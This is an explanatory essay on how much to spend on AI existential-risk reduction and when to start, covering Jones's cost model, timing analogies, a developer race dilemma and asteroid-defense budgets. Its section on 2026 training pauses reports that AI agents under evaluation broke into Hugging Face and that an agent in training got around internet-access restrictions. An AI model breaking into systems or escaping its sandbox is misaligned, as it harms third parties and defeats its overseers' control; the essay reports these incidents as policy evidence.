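All of these results concern financial losses. The risk-averse person turned down self-protection because they might pay for it, suffer the loss anyway and then badly need the money. That reason doesn't apply when the loss is death, since someone who pays for a precaution and dies anyway does not need the money.

Suppose the person with wealth of 10 has a 50 percent chance of dying instead of a 50 percent chance of losing 8, and can again pay 1.5 to cut the risk to 30 percent. If death has a utility of 0, the same as wealth of 1 on this scale, paying raises expected utility from 0.5 × ln 10 = 1.15 to 0.7 × ln 8.5 = 1.50. The person, who refused before, now accepts and would pay up to about 4.8.

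Cook and Graham point out that Ehrlich and Becker's theory deals with goods that people can value at a market price, and that irreplaceable goods need a theory of their own. For a person's own life, economists use separate utility functions for being alive and being dead. With u(w) for the utility of being alive with wealth w, v(w) for the utility of dying and leaving w behind, and p for the probability of death, the value of a statistical life is

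[u(w) − v(w)] / [(1 − p) × u′(w) + p × v′(w)].

The numerator is what the person would lose by dying. The denominator is the expected value of one more dollar, which is what they give up by paying for safety. When one person dies, their money still has some value to their heirs, so v′(w) is usually above zero. After extinction there are no heirs, and the expression becomes

[u(w) − v(w)] / [(1 − p) × u′(w)].

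The monetary value people place on their lives rises with the risk of extinction, because they are less likely to survive to spend the money. Economists call this the dead-anyway effect. At a 10 percent risk, a life is worth about 11 percent more in money than at no risk, and at a 50 percent risk it is worth twice as much. How much someone will pay for safety depends mainly on how much they value staying alive compared with what the money would otherwise buy.

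### Jones's estimate for AI

In his earlier work on AI, Jones asked how much risk would be worth taking for growth. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and asks how much it is worth spending to make it safer.

American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, which implies that a person would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. At the same rate, removing a 1 percent risk is worth $100,000 per person, more than the annual US income per head of about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, that is $5,000 per person each year, or between 5 and 6 percent of GDP.

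Jones compares this with what Americans gave up during the Covid-19 pandemic. The disease had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent, and the United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people stayed home and businesses closed. Many AI researchers put the risk from AI well above 0.3 percent, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. At current incomes, 4 percent of GDP is about $3,400 per person. By the cost-loss rule, that is worth paying if it lowers each person's risk of death by 0.034 percentage points, about a ninth of Covid's mortality rate. In 2020, using an early mortality estimate of 0.44 percent, Jones and two colleagues calculated that society would be willing to pay 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

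Covid has an advantage over the plane and the asteroid as a source case because people actually faced the danger and paid to reduce it. But an analogy meant to guide a decision also needs a verdict that nearly everyone accepts, and people still argue about whether the response to Covid was worth its cost. Jones accepts that the pandemic was short and that nobody can show 4 percent was the right amount. People could also see the disease spreading and had good reason to think staying at home would help. Still, the comparison shows that a rich country will give up a lot to avoid a less than 1 percent risk of death.

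To find the best amount to spend, Jones uses a model in which people give up some consumption now to reduce a single risk of extinction later. Spending removes part of the risk, each further dollar achieves less than the one before, and some of the risk remains however much people spend. They should keep spending until another dollar buys less safety than it is worth. At that point

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v,

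where s is the share of income that people spend on precaution, δ is the remaining risk, and v is the value of a life divided by a year's consumption. The symbol η stands for effectiveness, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Average consumption is about $56,000 a year, so v is about 180. With a risk of 1 percent and a cautious guess of 0.01 for η, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

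The full model's standard case assumes a 1 percent risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and a sum equal to one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. If the initial risk is 0.5 percent, the best share is 8.3 percent.

Since nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations. In each one, the computer drew a risk between 0 and 2 percent, a removable share between 0 and 100 percent, a value of life between $5 million and $15 million, and random values for effectiveness and timing. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent.

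### A problem with the model's costs

The standard case fails the cost-loss rule. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million.

The mismatch comes from the units in the March 2025 version of the model. Jones measures the value of life against one year's consumption, but the equations treat ten years of spending as if people gave up that share of their income for only one year. Counting all ten years makes precaution ten times as expensive. With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, the best amount to spend against a 1 percent risk is then zero. The 15.8 percent answer applies instead to a risk of 10 percent, the figure in the plane analogy, and the 8.3 percent answer to a risk of 5 percent. In most of the simulations, the best amount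 to spend would be zero. The rough calculation falls from 1.8 percent of GDP a year to about 0.18 percent.

This correction makes the probability matter more and weakens Jones's claim that people have enough reason to spend heavily even if they care only about themselves. Shulman and Thornley make a broader version of this claim in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*. Longtermists give great weight to the distant future and for that reason argue for large efforts to prevent catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley think this argument would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They recommend that governments use standard cost-benefit analysis, which they say already justifies spending much more on prevention.

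One of Jones's variations assumes that people also care about one future generation as large as the present population. This raises the best level of spending from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP in the standard case, and from zero to about 5 percent when ten years of costs are counted in full. At a 1 percent risk, therefore, concern for future people can determine whether a large program is worth having.

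### What happens if spending achieves little

Jones's results depend heavily on how effective the spending is. If spending a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk instead of half, the best spending falls from 15.8 to 7.2 percent of GDP. If it would remove only a tenth, the best spending is zero. The best spending is also zero if effectiveness stays at half but no amount of spending can remove more than a tenth of the total risk.

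The cost-loss rule leads to the same conclusion without the model. At $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. To break even, a program must lower the probability of extinction by its cost divided by that figure.

| Spending in the United States | Reduction in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $1 billion, once | 0.00003 percentage points |
| 1% of GDP for one year, about $310 billion | 0.009 percentage points |
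| 1% of GDP for ten years | 0.09 percentage points |
| 5% of GDP for twenty years | 0.9 percentage points |

At a 1 percent risk, spending 5 percent of GDP a year for twenty years is worthwhile only if it removes nearly all of the danger. A program that removed a tenth of the danger could justify spending about 1 percent of GDP a year for ten years.

The first few billion dollars are much easier to justify. A billion dollars of research breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by about 1 in 3.4 million. It may do far better if researchers have promising unfunded projects. In Jones's model, returns fall smoothly from the first dollar, so it cannot represent a few cheap measures that work very well, followed by expensive ones that hardly work.

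### What donors and investors spend now

Nobody publishes a complete total for spending on AI safety. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a regularly updated digest of grantmakers, lists figures totaling about $550 million for 2025 and about $1.8 billion for 2026. More than half of the 2026 total is an expected $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Many figures are best guesses, and the digest counts some money twice when one funder gives through another. It also leaves out what governments and AI companies spend on their own safety work.

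In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" and put it at 1 percent of American GDP or more. That is over $310 billion a year, about 170 times the grants expected for 2026. The corrected rough calculation gives 0.18 percent of GDP, or about $56 billion a year, which is still about 30 times those grants. Including the missing government and company spending would narrow the gap, but nobody knows by how much. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts private investment in AI in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025, roughly $500 for every dollar of safety grants that year.

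People can pay for precaution through lost output as well as through grants. Most of the 4 percent of GDP that Americans gave up during Covid was output they never produced, and it did not appear in any health budget. A company that delays a profitable AI system for six months likewise pays for safety in lost revenue, even if it spends nothing extra on research.

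## When to start preparing for an uncertain arrival

People who agree that a precaution is worth taking still have to decide when to start. In Russell's story, the aliens give 30 to 50 years' notice of their arrival, and humanity treats that as a reason to do nothing yet. Russell argues that a distant and uncertain date doesn't justify waiting if the preparations may take just as long.

### What has to be true of the visitors

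The judgement that humanity should start preparing at once depends on four conditions. The warning has to be credible, since most people would delete an email from a stranger claiming to be an alien. The visitors have to be more capable than humans, or humanity could deal with them after they landed. Their intentions have to be unknown, because nobody would hurry to prepare for visitors who were certain to be kind. And there has to be something useful to do now. Russell meets the second condition by making the sender a superior civilization. He does not say what humanity could usefully do now, but the reader may think of learning the aliens' language or agreeing on who should speak for Earth.

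Later writers changed some of these conditions. Geoffrey Hinton says people should be as worried about AI as if they had spotted an alien invasion fleet through a telescope. A fleet people can see is more credible than an email, but calling it an invasion fleet assumes the aliens are hostile, which is part of what critics dispute. In slides from August 2025, Jones asks how people would react to a spaceship near Pluto on its way to Earth. Like Scott Alexander before him, he leaves the ship's purpose open. If the ship traveled as fast as NASA's New Horizons probe, which took nine and a half years to reach Pluto, it would arrive sooner than Russell's aliens.

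In the 2025 essay *Y'all are over-complicating these AI-risk arguments*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight imagines aliens with an IQ of 300 coming to Earth and challenges the reader to claim that this would definitely be fine. The scenario specifies little besides the aliens' intelligence. Dynomight explained in a discussion with readers that the aim was to make the fewest assumptions. The aliens would be more worrying if they could multiply quickly, as AI might by running more copies, but critics could then reject that assumption because computing hardware may limit how fast AI can spread.

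One reader answered that the aliens would probably be fine for two hundred years, with the risk rising as their population approached 100,000. Intelligence alone does not determine when the danger begins. Dynomight accepted that the argument shows only that the risk is above zero, and that anyone who wants a particular policy has to compare risks and rewards. Dynomight thinks the risk justifies spending a lot but is not sure how to spend it, so Russell's fourth condition is unmet.

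### A race between two dates

In 2023 Russell told TIME that the important question is which happens first, the arrival of general-purpose AI or the discovery of how to make it safe. He thought the former had become much more likely.

A small model shows how waiting affects such a race. Suppose that the visitors are equally likely to arrive at any time from 10 to 50 years from now, and that preparation takes 20 years. If people start today, they finish in year 20 and are too late if the visitors come between years 10 and 20. That is 10 of the 40 possible years, or 25 percent. If they start in ten years, they finish in year 30 and are too late in 50 percent of cases. For a wait of w years followed by n years of preparation, the chance of being too late is

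(w + n − 10) / 40,

or 0 if the result is negative and 1 if it is above 1. Bostrom's model lets someone choose the launch date, whereas here nobody controls when the visitors come.

| Start | 5 years' preparation | 10 years' | 20 years' | 30 years' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0% | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| In 10 years | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| In 20 years | 37.5% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Ten years before arrival | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

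The average arrival date in this model is 30 years away. A planner who looked only at the average would think it safe to wait ten years before starting a 20-year program, but the program would finish too late half the time.

In the bottom row, people start preparing only when they can see what is coming, which in this example is ten years before it arrives. Whatever the arrival date, they are ready in time if preparation takes ten years or less, but not if it takes longer. Someone who recommends waiting for a clearer view therefore has to say how much warning there will be and how long preparation will take.

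### When waiting is the better choice

So far the model assumes that early work is as useful as later work. Robin Hanson doubts this in *Russell's Human Compatible*. In his version of the warning, some kind of "thing" will "interact" with us at an unknown time, and we will know much more about it a decade beforehand. He also compares the warning to being told in 1500 about nuclear weapons. He argues that people have almost always waited for fairly concrete designs before working out how to prevent particular failures, and that in the meantime it is usually best to build up general resources.

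Suppose there is money for only one attempt at preparation. People who start now have a 75 percent chance of finishing in time, but their work may not suit whatever arrives. If they wait ten years, they will know the design and their work will suit it, but they have only a 50 percent chance of finishing. With q for the probability that early work turns out to be suitable, starting now is better only if

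0.75 × q > 0.5,

which means that q must be above two thirds. If the early work has only an even chance of suiting the design, people should wait.

The answer changes if they can afford to start again. People who begin now and find in ten years that their work is useless can start over, in the same position as people who waited. If the early work was suitable, they are ten years ahead. Starting early can no longer reduce their chance of being ready, so they risk only the money.

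The amount of money worth risking depends on q. Assume that an arrival without preparation has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone and that preparation removes the danger. Starting ten years earlier then lowers the risk by 0.25 × q × 0.10. In Jones's calculation, American lives are worth about $3,400 trillion in total. At that value, early work with a 1 percent chance of being suitable is worth up to $850 billion. With a one-in-a-million chance, it is worth up to $85 million, which is still enough to pay for a research group. These sums ignore any discount for losses that are decades away, and nobody can check a guess of one in a million. But they show that "too early" may be a good objection to a vast program but not to a small one.

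Russell makes a small request and a large one. *Book Review* quotes a passage he borrowed from Scott Alexander, in which skeptics and believers agree that a couple of bright people should work on preliminary aspects of the problem and that nobody should panic. Hanson points out that Russell also wants AI researchers to stop building machines that pursue fixed objectives, which would transform the whole field. Hanson thinks Russell insists on starting even eighty years ahead because this second request is so large. A large task needs an early start, but it also wastes more effort if the early work is aimed at the wrong kind of machine.

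According to Jones's slides, his model recommends spending nothing when the product of three numbers is below 1: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years until the risk arrives, and the share of GDP that people would pay to eliminate the removable risk. In the standard case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, but it falls to 0.3 if all ten years of costs are counted. Early work aimed at the wrong design would reduce the first number, lowering the product further.

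Hanson's advice to save general resources also has a limit. Money invested at 3 percent a year grows by about a third in ten years, so saving is better if the money can buy the same work later and the work can be done just as quickly. Extra money does less to speed up work that has to happen in sequence, such as a long experiment whose result determines the next one.

The history of nuclear weapons also shows how short the useful period for preparation can be. A warning in 1500 would have come more than four centuries too soon. But the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and the first bomb exploded in 1945. Governments that waited for a concrete idea had at most twelve years to prepare.

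### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known analogy for waiting comes from Andrew Ng, who worked on AI at Stanford and Google before becoming chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In a 2015 interview with Splinter, *The case against killer robots*, he said he doesn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he doesn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In hundreds of years, he said, people may have colonized Mars and be dying there of pollution, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now."

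Ng claims that the problem is centuries away and that nobody knows how to work on it yet. If the first claim is right, the model supports him completely, because a 20-year program for an arrival at least 200 years away can start in 180 years without any risk of being late. In a talk at Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2017), Ng repeated the comparison and said that sentient AI, if it ever came, might take hundreds or thousands of years.

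But he admitted in a Quora answer, republished as *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, that nobody in the field could predict when the next research breakthrough would come, which makes an early arrival hard to rule out. Suppose someone is 95 percent sure that Ng is right about the centuries and gives a 5 percent chance to the model's range of 10 to 50 years. Early work with a 1 percent chance of being suitable is then worth a twentieth of $850 billion, or about $42 billion.

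Ng would answer that the money has better uses. In the same piece, he complains that fear of killer AI leads policymakers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom" while AI displaces workers. This objection is serious if the same officials and researchers have to handle both problems, but weaker against a program that recruits new people.

Russell replied with the example of the asteroid due in 2069. He argued that the right time to start depends on how long a solution takes to prepare as well as on when the problem will occur. The asteroid's date is known, and it was 50 years away when he published the example in 2019, so a project certain to take 20 years could have waited for 30. Russell would start at once because "we can't say in advance how much time is needed".

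Uncertainty about the length of the work has the same effect as uncertainty about the date. If deflecting the asteroid is equally likely to take any time from 10 to 60 years, people who start 50 years ahead fail in 20 percent of cases. If they wait ten years, they fail in 40 percent. The asteroid analogy cannot establish that AI safety resembles deflection, where engineers would know the object's path and the physics of pushing it. Hanson's word "thing" fairly describes what people knew about superintelligence in 2019.

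In *Human Compatible*, Russell also returned to the Mars analogy, comparing AI research to a plan to move the human race there without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat when they arrived. Overpopulation would come long after the first landing, if at all, but the lack of air would kill people on the first day. In Russell's view, the danger comes with the success AI researchers are working toward, so safety should be part of the plan for achieving it.

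The two Mars stories differ mainly on when the danger begins, and neither includes a reason for its timing. Ng's analogy fits if AI stays manageable for a long time after it matches human abilities, and Russell's fits if the first system to exceed them is already dangerous. Breathing on Mars is also an unusually easy problem to foresee, since mission planners know how much oxygen a person needs, but AI researchers have to guess which systems they will be trying to control.

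### Jet safety before the jet

Yann LeCun's analogy concerns the order of events more than dates. Electronic Specifier reports that LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a co-winner of the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told the BBC in 2023 that worrying about the safety of human-level AI was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had invented the turbojet yet, and engineers later made it extremely reliable.

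LeCun returned to the idea in May 2024, after a departing OpenAI researcher spoke of the need to learn to control ultra-intelligent AI, as Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* recounts. He replied on X that such urgency made no sense until someone had at least a faint idea of how to build a machine smarter than a house cat. A cat has a mental model of the physical world, persistent memory, and some ability to reason and plan, and he thought AI had none of these. His post, which Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun* reproduces, moved the aircraft analogy back to 1925 and imagined someone urgently demanding control over aircraft that could carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound.

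In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says there is "no question" that machines will someday match humans in all domains, though he thinks current systems don't come close to animals in planning or in understanding the physical world. His advice amounts to waiting for a signal. In the model, waiting is safe if the time between the first promising design and its widespread use is longer than the time needed to make the design safe.

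Jets took a long time to reach the public. Frank Whittle filed a patent for a turbojet in January 1930, a jet first flew in 1939, and airlines began carrying passengers on jets in 1952. Engineers who started work on safety when Whittle filed his patent would have had 22 years before the public flew on jets. But AI may spread much faster. LeCun himself recalls that within eighteen months of the first papers showing that deep learning improved speech recognition, basically every mobile speech recognition system used a neural network. A new kind of AI might be harder to deploy than better speech recognition, but it wouldn't need new runways, as jets did.

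Engineers also made jets safe partly by learning from disasters. In 1954, two Comets, the first model of jet airliner, broke up in flight within three months of each other, killing 56 people. Investigators traced the failures to metal fatigue, and designers built later airliners to withstand it. If an AI system's first failure could cause human extinction, developers could not rely on learning this way. LeCun can reply that smaller failures would come first and give developers time to react.

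Starting in 1925 is less absurd than he suggests. In 1926 the US Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, which gave officials the job of inspecting aircraft, licensing pilots and investigating accidents. Those officials couldn't have designed a safe jet engine, but regulators could build on this system when jets arrived. AI researchers and governments can likewise prepare in some ways before they have a design to work from, such as by training inspectors or agreeing to report accidents. Work on the controls for a particular future system is more likely to be wasted.

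Early warnings can do harm even if early research doesn't. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), LeCun calls fears of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive". He says some high school students are depressed because they have read that AI will wipe out humanity. That is a reason to be careful about what to tell the public, but researchers could still study the problem.

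### How the forecasts of 2026 affect "too early"

When Russell gave his eighty-year timeline in 2019, he thought superintelligence still needed several major breakthroughs. He thought this gave people "some breathing space", but warned that superintelligence could come suddenly if it needed only one. Forecasts made in 2026 mostly put advanced AI between the late 2020s and around 2050. Hinton, for example, told Fortune (2026) that AI might match Einstein within the next 20 years, though perhaps not in the next few. Forecasters use different definitions, and a machine as good as Einstein need not be a superintelligence, so their dates are only roughly comparable.

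The table applies the model to three sets of dates. The second treats every date from 2028 to 2050 as equally likely. The third has a middle estimate of 2050, with an uncertainty of 22 years in either direction. The second and third sets are only illustrations, because a range of different people's forecasts is not a probability distribution.

| Possible arrival dates | 20-year program, start now | 20-year program, start in ten years | 5-year program, start now | 5-year program, start in ten years |
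|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 50 years ahead | 25% too late | 50% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 2028 to 2050 | 82% | 100% | 14% | 59% |
| 2028 to 2072 | 41% | 64% | 7% | 30% |

Even someone who expects AI around 2050 has more reason to hurry than in the original example, because their range includes dates only two years away. Ng's objection would be sound if AI were hundreds of years away, but that is far outside the range of these forecasts. LeCun's objection is less affected, since we would still lack the design even if AI were expected sooner, though we would have less time to prepare once the design appeared.

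A near arrival date also weakens the case for long programs. Someone who is certain that superintelligence will arrive before 2030 should not start a 20-year program to prepare for it, because even a five-year program begun today would finish too late. That person should look for measures that work within months, or for a way to postpone the arrival, though the people who received the aliens' email could not postpone theirs.

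## Who creates the threat and who can stop it

Unlike Russell's aliens, who will arrive whatever humanity does, superintelligence will arrive only if people build it. This seems to make AI the easier problem, but the people best placed to stop AI development gain financially from continuing it, an incentive that doesn't exist with an asteroid.

### Who is exposed, who gains and who decides

In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2018) first sorts the people concerned with a risk by role into those exposed to it, those who benefit, and those who decide. One person can have several roles, and the next step is to look for ethically troubling combinations.

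| Case | Who is exposed | Who benefits from the risky act | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | The passengers | The passengers and the airline | Each passenger |
| Heart surgery | The patient | The patient | The patient |
| Asteroid | Everyone | Nobody | Governments, about the response only |
| AI | Everyone | Developers and investors, and perhaps everyone later | Developers, and governments that could restrict them |

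The passenger and the patient each have all three roles, so they can avoid the risk by refusing. An engineer who resigns from an AI company gives up a salary but remains just as exposed to the risk from AI.

A closer comparison would be a plane carrying explosives over a city. The airline earns the fee, the residents below share the risk, and a resident who never buys a ticket is no safer. Most people would still want the plane grounded at a 10 percent risk, but only the airline or its regulator can ground it, so the residents can protect themselves only by persuading one of the two.

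### Two developers and a 10 percent risk

Suppose two companies can each proceed with a powerful AI system or pause. If either proceeds, there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster in which each would lose 500, so each faces an expected loss of 0.10 × 500, or 50. A company that proceeds alone earns 60. If both proceed, they compete, and each earns 30. The table gives company A's result first and company B's second.

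| | B pauses | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −50, 10 |
| A proceeds | 10, −50 | −20, −20 |

If B pauses, A gets 10 by proceeding and 0 by pausing. If B proceeds, A loses 20 by proceeding and 50 by pausing. Proceeding is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both companies proceed and lose 20 each, although neither is reckless or mistaken about the danger. If both had paused, neither would have lost anything. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

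The companies face the dilemma just described only when the risk is between 6 and 12 percent. Above 12 percent, neither company gains by proceeding alone, so each would pause if it were sure that the other would. Below 6 percent, both companies gain when both proceed, and neither wants an agreement. At 5 percent, each expects to gain 30 − 25, or 5, but a bystander who earns nothing from AI and would also lose 500 in a disaster expects to lose 25. An agreement that suits the developers may therefore leave everyone else at risk.

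Developers often say that someone else will build the technology anyway. In the example this excuse works, because a second company adds nothing to the danger. But suppose that each company's system carries an independent 10 percent risk. The chance of disaster is then 19 percent if both proceed. The second company earns 30 but adds 45 to its own expected loss, so it should stay out even if its rival goes ahead. With these earnings, the excuse works only if the second company adds less than 6 percentage points to the risk.

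The dilemma has two obvious ways out. A government could impose a penalty of more than 30 on any company that proceeds, which would make pausing better whatever the rival did. Or each company could promise to pause for as long as the other does. A company that breaks this promise earns the higher rate only until its rival notices and resumes, so it comes out ahead only if it has the market to itself for more than two thirds of the earning period. Quick detection is therefore enough to make the promise hold.

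Detection does not help if the companies disagree about the danger. A company that puts the risk at 1 percent expects to gain 25 when both proceed, so it would turn down the agreement. Tegmark calls the competition to build superintelligence a "suicide race", but a developer who shared that view would be much easier to bargain with than one who sees hardly any risk.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each briefly paused some training on their own, though Tegmark had written in 2023 that no player could pause alone. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement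 learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in some of its higher-risk training.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters then reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped plans to release its next model in October.

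These pauses show that a leading developer can stop on its own for weeks, but they followed failures in the companies' own systems or safety tests. A company whose agents attack other businesses may face investigations and lose customers, so it has selfish reasons to stop and fix the problem. The pauses are weaker evidence that a company would give up large earnings to protect everyone else from a disaster that has not yet begun.

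OpenAI's competitors did not stop with it. Within a week of its September announcement, Google presented a new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that, under the policy Anthropic adopted in February, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The two-developer example predicts such a policy, because pausing while a rival proceeds gives the worst result in the table.

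On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposes outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators whether or not other companies did, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. An agreement to pause would need a way to detect violations quickly, which evaluators could provide, but neither company has promised to pause if the other does. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

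Six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September. It covers internal controls and outside auditors. But it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it does not impose the penalty that would change the companies' choices.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

People's responses also complicate any forecast of an AI disaster. Suppose the risk is 10 percent if governments do nothing and 2 percent if they regulate, and they regulate only when the published forecast is above 5 percent. If forecasters publish 10 percent, governments regulate and the risk is 2 percent. If forecasters publish 2 percent, governments do nothing and the risk is 10 percent, so no single number would be right. Forecasters can avoid this problem by publishing both figures and saying which policy each one assumes.

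A forecast can also bring about what it predicts. At a risk of 15 percent in the two-developer example, each company would pause if it were certain that its rival would too. If q is the probability that the rival proceeds, the expected result is −15 − 30q for proceeding and −75q for pausing, so proceeding is better when q is above one third. If a company hears that the race is unstoppable often enough to put q above that level, it will join the race, even though both companies would prefer to stop.

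In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), an interviewee says history shows that people don't inevitably build every technology that promises profit and power. In a race of this kind, convincing the developers of that could itself reduce the danger.

### How the world prepares for an asteroid

Predicting an asteroid's path does not change it, and the asteroid stays on that path until somebody deflects it. Governments have also agreed in advance on what to do at particular levels of risk. The International Asteroid Warning Network tracks dangerous objects, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), which the United Nations endorsed in 2013, plans how to deflect them. *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* sets out the rules that SMPAG's members accepted in 2017.

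| Response | Probability of impact | Size of object | Time before impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a warning | Above 1% | Above 10 meters | Any |
| Prepare on the ground | Above 10% | Above 20 meters | Within 20 years |
| Plan space missions | Above 1% | Above 50 meters | Within 50 years |

The 1 percent threshold for warnings is a compromise between alarming people unnecessarily and telling them too late. Preparation on the ground can wait until the probability of impact reaches 10 percent, because by then astronomers can work out which places lie in the asteroid's possible path. Mission planning starts at a lower probability and up to 50 years ahead, since a spacecraft may first have to visit the asteroid and leave a radio transponder to track it. The rules reflect how long each response takes, and Russell thinks the response to AI should be timed the same way.

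In January 2025 an asteroid called 2024 YR4 became the first to trigger a formal notification to all UN member states, according to the Global Challenges Foundation. It had a 1.3 percent chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. Astronomers put its size at 40 to 90 meters, large enough to devastate a city but far too small to cause extinction.

NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that the probability then rose to 3.1 percent on 18 February, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. The European Space Agency (ESA) put it at 2.8 percent that day. NASA's estimate fell to 1.5 percent on 19 February, to 0.28 percent after the next night's observations, and soon afterwards to 0.004 percent. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) reports that a small chance of a collision with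 the Moon remained until observations by the James Webb Space Telescope ruled it out in February 2026.

The estimated chance of impact rose before it fell because better observations narrowed the asteroid's possible positions, not because astronomers had made a mistake. Suppose the asteroid could be anywhere along a line 100 Earth widths long that includes Earth. The chance of impact is about 1 percent. If better observations shorten the line to 33 Earth widths and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3 percent. If further observations shorten the line so that it no longer includes Earth, the chance drops to almost zero. ESA (2025) explained during the scare that it expected a rise for this reason.

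SMPAG considered the asteroid on 31 January and 5 February, and decided both times that it was too early to recommend a mission. Waiting was sensible because the impact was almost eight years away and astronomers could learn more on every clear night. Nobody has a comparable way to observe the risk from AI. The two space agencies' estimates differed by a tenth, while those of the AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament still differed by a factor of about eight after months of discussion.

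The agreed rules partly support Tegmark's asteroid analogy, because they call for mission planning long before the probability of impact reaches his 10 percent. But they leave the decision to launch for later, so they support preparing a way to stop AI development more than they support stopping it now.

### What people actually pay for asteroid defense

Nobody profits from asteroids, and almost nobody opposes stopping them, so countries might be expected to spend as much on protection as it is worth. In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) examined what countries spend on this protection to check Jones's estimate of how much to spend on AI safety.

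In 2005 Congress told NASA to find at least 90 percent of near-Earth objects 140 meters or larger by 2020, but at first provided little money for the search. Serious work on deflection began in 2015 with funding for DART, a spacecraft that changed the path of a harmless asteroid in 2022. Chevalier puts the total cost of American asteroid defense generously at $3 billion. She estimates the annual chance of an impact fatal to the United States, or to a substantial part of it, at 2.4 in a million, and guesses that the program has halved it. Over ten years, that lowers the probability by

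0.5 × 2.4 × 10 = 12 in a million.

Across 340 million Americans, this saves about 4,080 lives on average. The cost is about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of Jones's benchmark of $7.5 million. If AI safety were funded at the same rate, it would receive far less than Jones recommends.

Chevalier calls the calculation rough. Nearly half of the 2.4 in a million comes from smaller asteroids that might destroy an American city, but the calculation treats each of them as killing the whole population. Without them, the cost rises to about $1.2 million per life. Counting benefits after the first ten years would lower it again. The cost per life could also be low even if Americans place a high value on survival, because they may have bought the cheapest protection first and found that more money would achieve little. Chevalier assumes that each dollar achieves as much as the last. She acknowledges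 that a less favorable assumption would raise the implied value, but still thinks spending is probably low.

Lack of public support does not seem to explain this. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9 percent of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defense, and 60 percent thought it should be the agency's highest priority. She suggests that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or may find it hard to judge how much to spend on a very unlikely disaster. Judging how much to spend is harder for AI, because there is no agreed probability for the public to look up.

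Free-riding is another explanation. A country that deflects an asteroid pays the full cost, but everyone on Earth is safer. If we count all 8 billion people and only the asteroids large enough to threaten civilization, the American program costs about $50,000 per life saved. That would be a bargain for a world government, but Americans receive only about 4 percent of the benefit. Chevalier estimates that Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend hardly anything.

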